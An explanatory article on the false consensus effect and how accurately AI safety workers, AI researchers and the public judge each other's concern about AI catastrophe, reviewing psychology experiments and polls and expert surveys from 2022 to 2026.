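# False consensus and the AI safety community's sense of public and expert concern

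## What is the false consensus effect, and has it been found among people who work on AI risk?

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it give. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with students and everyday choices. It is relevant to any group that makes claims about how many other people agree with it, including the AI safety community.

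The AI safety community is made up of overlapping groups that work to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. It includes alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and safety staff at AI companies. It also includes many rationalists, members of a community centred on the forum LessWrong that studies reasoning and was early to argue that AI could be catastrophic. Effective altruists (EAs), who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, supply much of the money and many of the recruits. When someone in these groups says that the public is worried too, or that most AI researchers are, they are relying on a second-order belief, which is a belief about what other people believe.

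Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the effect and gave its best-known demonstration in *The “False Consensus Effect”*. They asked 80 Stanford undergraduates, who had come for an experiment on "communication techniques", to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. Each student privately agreed or refused, and then estimated what percentage of their peers would agree. Across the two signs, 60% agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 62.2% of their peers would too, while those who refused estimated 33.0%, so each group thought it was in the majority.

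Ross and colleagues also found the effect when they asked 80 other students about their habits, traits and expectations. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category gave a higher estimate of how common it was than students who didn't. The largest gaps were in expectations about the future. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade guessed that 63.3% of students expected the same, while those who didn't expect it guessed 34.6%. Expectations about the use of nuclear weapons followed the same pattern. A belief that AI will or won't end in catastrophe is also a forecast that nobody can yet check.

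### Relative and absolute error

The definition compares two groups' guesses with each other, not with the true figure. Ross and colleagues pointed out that a man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him. They predicted only that he finds his choice less odd than other people do.

Their own data contain a case where the distinction matters. With the "Eat at Joe's" sign, 70% of the students agreed to wear the board. The wearers guessed 60.8% and the refusers 43.3%, so both groups guessed too low. (With only forty students, that gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap for "Repent", 63.5% against 23.3%, is far beyond it.)

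The same thing could happen with worry about AI. In a hypothetical country where 73% of the public is worried, worried people might guess that 60% are, and unworried people might guess 40%. The 20-point difference between their guesses would be a false consensus effect, and not a small one, but both groups would guess too low, the worried by 13 points and the unworried by 33. An activist there who said that six in ten citizens shared the worry would be showing the effect while understating public support.

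In other cases, people who show the effect do overestimate how common their view is, usually when few people hold it. In another of the 1977 studies, students imagined a course in which they could vote for individual or group term papers. Only 20% preferred group papers, and that minority guessed that 54.1% of their peers would too. Whether false consensus would lead worried people to overestimate their numbers therefore depends heavily on how common the worry is.

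Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. It can coexist with false consensus, although the two are usually treated as opposites. That is a fair description of how people experience them, since people overestimate how many others agree with them in false consensus and underestimate it in pluralistic ignorance. But if the guesses in the invented country were lowered to 45% among the worried and 30% among the unworried, both would be present. The worried would still guess higher than the unworried, which is the false consensus effect, yet they would believe they were a minority when they made up 73% of the population. Ross and colleagues explicitly allowed for this combination.

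They also proposed several causes. People associate with others who share their background and outlook, so they judge what is common from a biased sample. Their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. People also fill in vague descriptions differently. For example, a student who pictures jeering passers-by will refuse to wear the sandwich board and expect others to refuse too. This last mechanism could easily affect surveys about "worry about AI", because the phrase is vague. Someone who takes it to mean lost jobs and someone who takes it to mean human extinction may give different answers for themselves, and different guesses about everyone else, even if they hold the same views about AI.

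### Dawes's objection

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students may not have reasoned badly, even though the word "false" suggests they did. As Krueger and Clement (1994) recount in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Dawes went back to the 1977 data and treated each student's own choice as a sample of one from the population.

Let *θ* be the share of people who would agree to wear the board, and suppose that a student starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). A student who would agree has observed one "yes", which makes each value of *θ* more credible in proportion to *θ*. The resulting density is 2*θ*, and its mean is 2/3. A student who would refuse has observed one "no" and, by the same steps, arrives at 1/3. If both reason perfectly and know only their own choices, their estimates should therefore differ by 33 points, compared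 with the 29-point difference found in the sandwich-board experiment.

Dawes (1999) later complained that even some psychology professors failed to see that if the frequency of a behaviour is evidence about what an individual will do, then what an individual does is also evidence about how common the behaviour is.

But this defence weakens as other evidence comes in, because one's own view should then count for less. With a uniform prior, someone who has seen *k* "yes" answers among *n* people should estimate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If two people disagree but have heard from the same 20 strangers, each has 21 answers, including their own, and their estimates should differ by only 1/23, or about four percentage points.

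Krueger and Clement tested whether people make this adjustment. In one experiment, 122 students estimated how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, for which the true rates were known. On all 40, the students who agreed with the statement gave a higher average estimate than those who did not. Students also tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they personally endorsed. This overestimation is the part of the effect that sound inference cannot explain, and its correlation with endorsement was modest, at 0.16. Explaining the bias to students beforehand did not significantly reduce it, nor did showing them the right answer after every guess, or doing both. In a further experiment, the bias persisted even when students saw unanimous answers from 20 randomly chosen others. Dawes seems to have been right about part of the effect, but there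 also seems to be a real bias.

Applying the formula to the AI safety community raises a further difficulty, because the formula is valid only if the people observed are a random sample. An alignment researcher might count 20 colleagues, find that all of them are worried about AI, and add herself. Applied naively, the rule gives 22/23, so she should estimate that 96% of the public is worried. But if they all took their jobs because they were worried, she would observe the same thing whether the public was terrified or indifferent. Her observation then carries no information about the public, and her estimate should stay at one half, where it started.

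Selection is rarely that complete, but partial selection can still distort her impression of the public. Suppose 30% of the public is worried, and a worried person is ten times as likely as an unworried one to be among her acquaintances. Then about 81% of her acquaintances will be worried. Her own opinion is also weaker evidence of what the public thinks, since she would not be in the field without it. Ross and colleagues rightly noted that a biased circle does not force anyone into error. She can correct for the bias, though if she is keenly aware that her circle is unusual, she might overcorrect, deciding that nobody outside it cares and overlooking many people who agree with her.

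### What the community believes about itself

The most direct evidence of what people in these circles think their community believes comes from two surveys that AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, ran in 2024. About 250 EAs answered one survey and about 125 alignment researchers answered the other. AE Studio recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. People rated a series of statements on a five-point scale, first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community as a whole believes X".

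EAs overestimated how promising other EAs found AI risk as a cause. They expected AI risk and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) to be rated the most promising of various causes, with a mean of 4.43, but the actual mean was 3.84. Most EAs in the sample considered AI risk "somewhat promising" and thought that the others would call it "very promising". About a quarter agreed that causes concerned with the very long-term future should be the movement's primary focus, but respondents had predicted that more than 40% would.

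The alignment researchers did better in one respect, predicting quite accurately which research directions their colleagues favoured. But they misjudged their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

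AE Studio described these results as a false consensus effect, but that label doesn't fit well. Testing for the effect means splitting respondents by their own view and comparing the two groups' guesses, for instance the guesses of EAs who rate AI risk "very promising" with those of EAs who don't. (The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could run this test.) AE Studio's headline comparison instead sets the whole group's guesses against its actual views, which measures whether the group is right about itself. The errors also run in the wrong direction for false consensus as most people understand it. The typical EA in the sample was lukewarm but believed that the others were keen, and the typical alignment researcher doubted that AGI was five years away but believed that the others expected it. The second case matches the definition of pluralistic ignorance almost word for word, and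 the first comes close.

One possible cause is that members infer the movement's opinion from where its largest funders put their grants, and so attribute the funders' priorities to everyone. AE Studio observed that the causes that received the most funding matched what EAs predicted about each other's views better than the views EAs themselves reported.

These findings depend on the samples being sound, which several readers doubted. The most serious challenge came from the team behind the EA Survey, a much larger poll of the movement. Its respondents overall ranked global poverty only marginally ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare behind both. The more than 500 who worked for EA organisations ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different questions, one about how promising a cause was and the other about how much of the movement's resources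 it should get. It added that its respondents all spent more than five hours a week on a specific cause. The EA Survey team answered that its pattern also held among highly active people, and AE Studio agreed that it would give more weight to the larger survey's figures on priorities for practical decisions.

The dispute affects how to interpret the main result. AE Studio pointed out, as reassurance, that its respondents' predictions resembled what the EA Survey had found in 2020. But the resemblance could also mean that the 250 EAs predicted their movement's views fairly well and that the sample was unrepresentative. The difference in wording between the two surveys makes it hard to tell.

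Critics of the alignment survey suspected it had attracted junior people with time to spare. One respondent had heard of it through the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was then short of money, and had filled it in partly to send the programme $40. AE Studio answered that only 7 of 124 respondents reported being involved with the camp, about 80% had funding for their work, and about three quarters had more than a year's experience. The respondents also included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These answers are reasonable, but the make-up of the sample did affect some results. Around 55% of the researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with around 75% of those who had not.

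In an older case, an insider does seem to have overestimated agreement. A member of the community publicly guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a catastrophic failure to solve AI safety above 10%. In a later survey with a similar question, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave a chance above 10%. This is weak evidence because it rests on one guess and 19 answers, and the guesser thought that opinion in the field might have shifted before the survey.

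### What AI researchers believe about each other

A better-designed study covers a neighbouring group, people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) surveyed them for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. They reported on 327 active researchers, each with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, about 5% of everyone who met that standard. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of their peers would agree by picking one of five 20-percentage-point ranges.

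| Statement | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 57% | 73% |
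| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

The first row shows the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual opinion. Researchers believed that nearly half of their colleagues were convinced of the power of scale, but only one in six were. These opinions date from 2022 and are weak evidence of what the field thinks now. Michael and colleagues suspected that popular discussion of large models had not reflected the research community's views.

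The average prediction on the catastrophe question was almost exactly right. Some of the other close matches may be luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) warned that people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%. Such guesses look accurate when opinion is evenly split, as it was on both AGI questions. The catastrophe result is harder to explain this way, because the true figure and the average guess were both well below 50%. Even when the average is right, individual predictions can be far off. Across the whole survey, respondents who said they were "completely confident" in their predictions did worst, missing by 20.9 points on average, while the "slightly confident" did best, missing by 18.5.

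So in 2022 this group of AI researchers had, on average, a good idea of how many of their colleagues took the possibility of a catastrophe seriously. Like AE Studio's headline figures, these averages show how accurately a group estimates its own views, but not whether the worried researchers guessed higher than the unworried ones.

### Guesses about the public

Research on what ordinary people believe about each other's attitudes to AI is recent, and most of it concerns using AI rather than fearing it. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, combines an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments of roughly 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it themselves. People may, however, overestimate how much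 others use AI. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, described research in which people expected others to use AI tools for their messages more often than they would themselves.

Neither result transfers easily to existential risk, because someone can like a chatbot and still fear where the technology is heading. So members of the public who underestimate each other's enthusiasm for AI might overestimate each other's alarm, or underestimate both.

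No published survey appears to have asked people who work on AI safety to predict the result of a public opinion poll. AE Studio asked them to predict one another's views, and Michael and colleagues asked people in a different profession to predict their peers' views. A direct test would ask safety workers and people who don't share their worry to answer an existing poll question, then guess how the public answered it. The difference between the two groups' guesses would measure false consensus, and comparing the guesses with the poll result would show how far off each group was.

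## How worried is the public about AI, and how much does that worry weigh?

Pollsters have been asking Americans about AI since before ChatGPT was released. Their figures for public worry range from single digits to more than 70%, largely because they asked about different things.

### The first polls on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and executives signed it. A few days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, showed the statement to about 2,400 US adults. From their answers, it estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

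Most adults seem to worry little about AI in their daily lives, even if the public shares the AI safety community's main worry. In April, Rethink Priorities had asked another sample how much they worried day to day about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The answers in June were much the same. The April respondents also picked the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named causes with 4%.

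In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their view of the CAIS statement in their own words. Among those who disagreed with it, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought AI was not yet a threat. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so some of them might still want action on AI. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because respondents can call one more thing a priority without giving up another.

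The polling company YouGov had asked Americans that spring to rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. It found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion scored lower than AI. YouGov set no time limit, so respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. When Rethink Priorities did set limits, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

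In its June poll, Rethink Priorities also asked people to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. The average is the figure most open to misuse, because a minority with very high estimates pulled it up.

Respondents to the April poll also guessed what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who gave that answer for themselves. If those answers were honest, people slightly overestimated each other's alarm, which is the opposite of what pluralistic ignorance would produce. Rethink Priorities cautioned that some respondents might have played down their own fears.

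Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, in 2023 to turn public concern about AI into regulation. In AIPI's first poll, which YouGov conducted that summer, 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

### How opinion has changed

Few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI for long. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, describes comparable opinion data as rare. The Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, is an exception. It asks whether the increased use of AI "in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

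McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed within two points of that level since.

The total stayed steady, but some age groups moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

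Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, and much of the concern it measures may be about work. McClain and Park also reported that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) asked about the next 10 years and found a similar rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79%.

Concern that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. An activist whose friends are mostly liberal could therefore have seen worry spread quickly through her own circle and assumed that the same was happening across the country.

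Other questions show a similar divide. In YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

### The polls of September 2026

Several national polls appeared in the second half of September 2026, after prominent warnings from inside the AI industry. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, so the polls measured the opinions of a public that had just heard a lot about the danger.

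The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

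AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

The highest figure for fear of catastrophe came on 30 September, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33%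 chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The AI safety community works on both dangers but is most closely associated with the loss of control to AI systems.

Quinnipiac's 73% isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 2023 finding that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. People agree much more readily that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will cause the end of humanity, so the 27-point difference doesn't show how much worry rose. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March 2026, well before the September warnings. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

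The choice of answers also affected the results. Politico's poll offered two options, and 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue probably want something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, similarly reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

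### Concern, probability, rank and salience

Two days after Politico's poll came out, the news site Futurism reported it under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). But the respondents had rated a risk, and a person can think a risk moderate without being terrified. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April, people could choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". For the headline to be right, the share of frightened people would have had to more than double in under six months.

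Polls about AI and catastrophe measure at least four things:

- whether people express concern when a pollster names the danger
- how probable they think it is
- how it ranks against other dangers
- its salience, meaning how much it is on their minds and affects their choices, including their votes

YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three causes they thought most likely to lead to human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about both probability and salience.

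| Measure | What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern when prompted | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Estimated probability | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| Rank | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov, August 2025 |
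| Salience | AI is one of their two top issues | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |

These answers don't contradict each other. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that "concerned" in a survey question can refer to how likely people think an outcome is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, because the outcome would be so bad. So the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans expect a disaster.

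The results of ranking questions depend on how many dangers people can pick. When YouGov had respondents rate each danger separately in 2023, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. When respondents could pick up to three dangers in 2025, 16% chose AI, far behind nuclear war (55%) and climate change (34%). In Rethink Priorities' poll, which allowed only one pick, 4% chose AI. The lists and years differ, but much of the drop must come from the format, because a single-pick question doesn't record concern about AI from people who rank it second.

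Catastrophe also ranks low among people's worries about AI itself. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns on a five-point scale. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence, which Clearer Thinking defined as AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and might shape civilisation in harmful ways, came 13th. Its exact place is uncertain because many scores were close, but it was clearly below the top three. Even so, the average respondent was at least "somewhat concerned" about it.

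In the same study, people who worried more about one of the 16 issues tended to worry more about all of them, and one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A poll figure for concern about any one issue, such as superintelligence, may therefore mostly reflect general unease about AI.

The Argument's poll is the best evidence on salience. Jain reported that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and that 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among the other 73% of voters, roughly one in eighteen ranked AI in their top two, or about 4% of all voters. These derived figures are approximate because of rounding, but they suggest that voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than others to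 treat AI as a leading political issue.

One explanation is that people see AI as a problem for society more than for themselves. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Clearer Thinking found that 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects themselves, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compared it with abortion, where the political damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

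The Argument's poll also predates the September warnings, and a top-two question is a hard test because AI has to displace issues such as the cost of living. A low score means that very few voters were putting AI first in early June, unprompted by events, but not that they would ignore it if a candidate made it a main theme.

### Do advocacy groups' polls lead respondents?

AIPI wants AI regulation, so it has a motive to word its questions in ways that produce support. In June 2026, before asking about government testing of advanced models, AIPI (2026) told respondents that the tests would focus on national security risks, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Critics might object to this wording because it gave people who had never heard of the policy a strong reason to favour it before they answered.

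But pollsters with no stake in the matter also find large majorities for regulation. In April 2026 YouGov asked whether AI should be more regulated, less regulated or neither, without describing any dangers. 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards, even though its question mentioned slower development as a drawback.

AIPI's 2023 result on the speed of development, 72% to 8%, can be compared with three 2026 polls that asked whether AI was moving too fast. In a January Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% said too quickly and 6% too slowly. AP-NORC's figures were 64% and 8%. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll put the "too fast" share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AIPI's 72% is one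 point above the highest of these. The comparison is rough because the polls are three years apart and thinking that AI is moving too fast isn't quite the same as wanting to slow it down.

YouGov and Rethink Priorities both asked about a pause on some AI research in 2023, and their results are a better guide to the effect of wording. YouGov tried three versions of the question and found 58–61% in support. In one version, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The more balanced wording may have lowered support by 7 to 10 points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

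Rethink Priorities, which has ties to effective altruism, got the less alarming result here and again on a broader question. Early in 2023, Monmouth University, which has no stake in AI policy, found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities found 48%. The two pollsters offered different answer choices, and Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. But their results differed even when the wording was nearly identical. On whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, Monmouth found 55% in favour in January and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April.

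Clearer Thinking tested whether frightening detail raises concern. Half of its respondents read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description included the possible end of all life on Earth. Across the 16 issues, average concern on a scale from 0 to 4 was only 0.14 points higher in the group that read more, and the difference was not statistically significant.

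Views on particular policies may be easier to shift, because many people haven't formed any. When YouGov asked in April whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 30% were not sure. Rethink Priorities worried that some answers about AI were "pseudo-opinions" that respondents had made up on the spot. So although other polls strongly support an advocacy group's claim that most Americans want AI regulated, the group's figure for support of a specific bill may reflect how it described the bill more than what respondents already thought.

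## How worried are AI researchers, and is there a consensus?

AI researchers know the technology better than the public does, so people on both sides of the argument about AI risk cite them for support. The newest figure, from November 2026, is in Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which reported that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

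In 2023 the research group AI Impacts similarly asked researchers what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. If the two samples are comparable, researchers have become much more cautious. But a preference for slower progress doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

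The main evidence on how worried AI researchers are, and whether they agree, is still AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The group ran another in 2024 and promised in its *FAQ* to release the results "soon", but it doesn't appear to have published them.

### The 5% median

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results. The team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before in six leading AI research outlets. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the recruitment. Of the 20,066 email addresses the team found, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. After a pilot that compared paid and unpaid invitations, the team offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

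Nearly everyone answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, the team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. For the other, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

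| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
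| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

As in Rethink Priorities' poll of the public, a minority with very high answers pulled the means above the medians. In the first row, half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce the mean of 16.2%. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

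Advocates can accurately say that AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average, but fewer than half of the researchers gave even 10%. Quoting only the 5% median leaves out a large group who think a catastrophe is a serious possibility. Reporting the share who gave at least 10% avoids both problems, though that share depends on how the question is worded.

The median in the second row is twice that in the first, even though it should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2022. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific danger seems to have made it feel more likely.

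Most of these researchers (68%) also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### The 3% who worry most about existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) deliberately avoided asking for probabilities in their survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Of the respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

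They also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% were about existential risk. The team announced its findings in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not."

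That conclusion doesn't follow. The question asked only for each person's top answer, like the single-pick poll on causes of extinction. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, but is almost certain that it will flood the internet with false information, might well name misinformation. She could also believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, since she sees a 95% chance that AI won't cause extinction, in which case it could do a great deal of good.

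The same combination appears within Grace and colleagues' survey, which also produced the 5% median. They asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern alone.

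People can also expect enormous change without dwelling on it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher's essay, describes colleagues who say AI will surely soon surpass people at every cognitive task but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts' main question put extinction and severe disempowerment together. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, and fewer if some answers fell into more than one. A total of 8.4% would be close to the share for misinformation, although some of the answers about alignment may have concerned milder failures. No worry appeared in more than about a tenth of the answers, so the low figure for existential risk doesn't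 show that researchers are especially dismissive of it.

### How far to trust the two surveys

Critics have challenged AI Impacts over its funding, the framing of its survey questions and non-response. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported researchers' concerns about the group's funding from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their project's funders.

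AI Impacts replied that it had little reason to please anyone because money for such work was easy to find, and that much of the funding went to respondents to make the sample more representative. This is a decent answer to the suspicion that the group slanted its results, but people who worry about extinction still chose to ask about it.

The UCL team objected that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides the variety of their concerns. Grace and colleagues accept part of this, warning that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". AI Impacts also concedes that calling its result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because many respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

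Nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't, could be a bigger problem, since 85% of the people AI Impacts reached did not take part. If worried researchers were keener to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts has several replies:

- 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
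- Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median was still 5%.

The third reply is the strongest, because people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about it. Sceptics may still have stayed away, though. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so, and two of the twelve who replied said they disliked the effects such research might have. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common that objection was.

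But that reply also raises doubt about what the 5% means. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the number may be a rough way of saying "unlikely, but possible". A 2023 experiment gives some reason to suspect this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports that when the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed some rare events for comparison, such as a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

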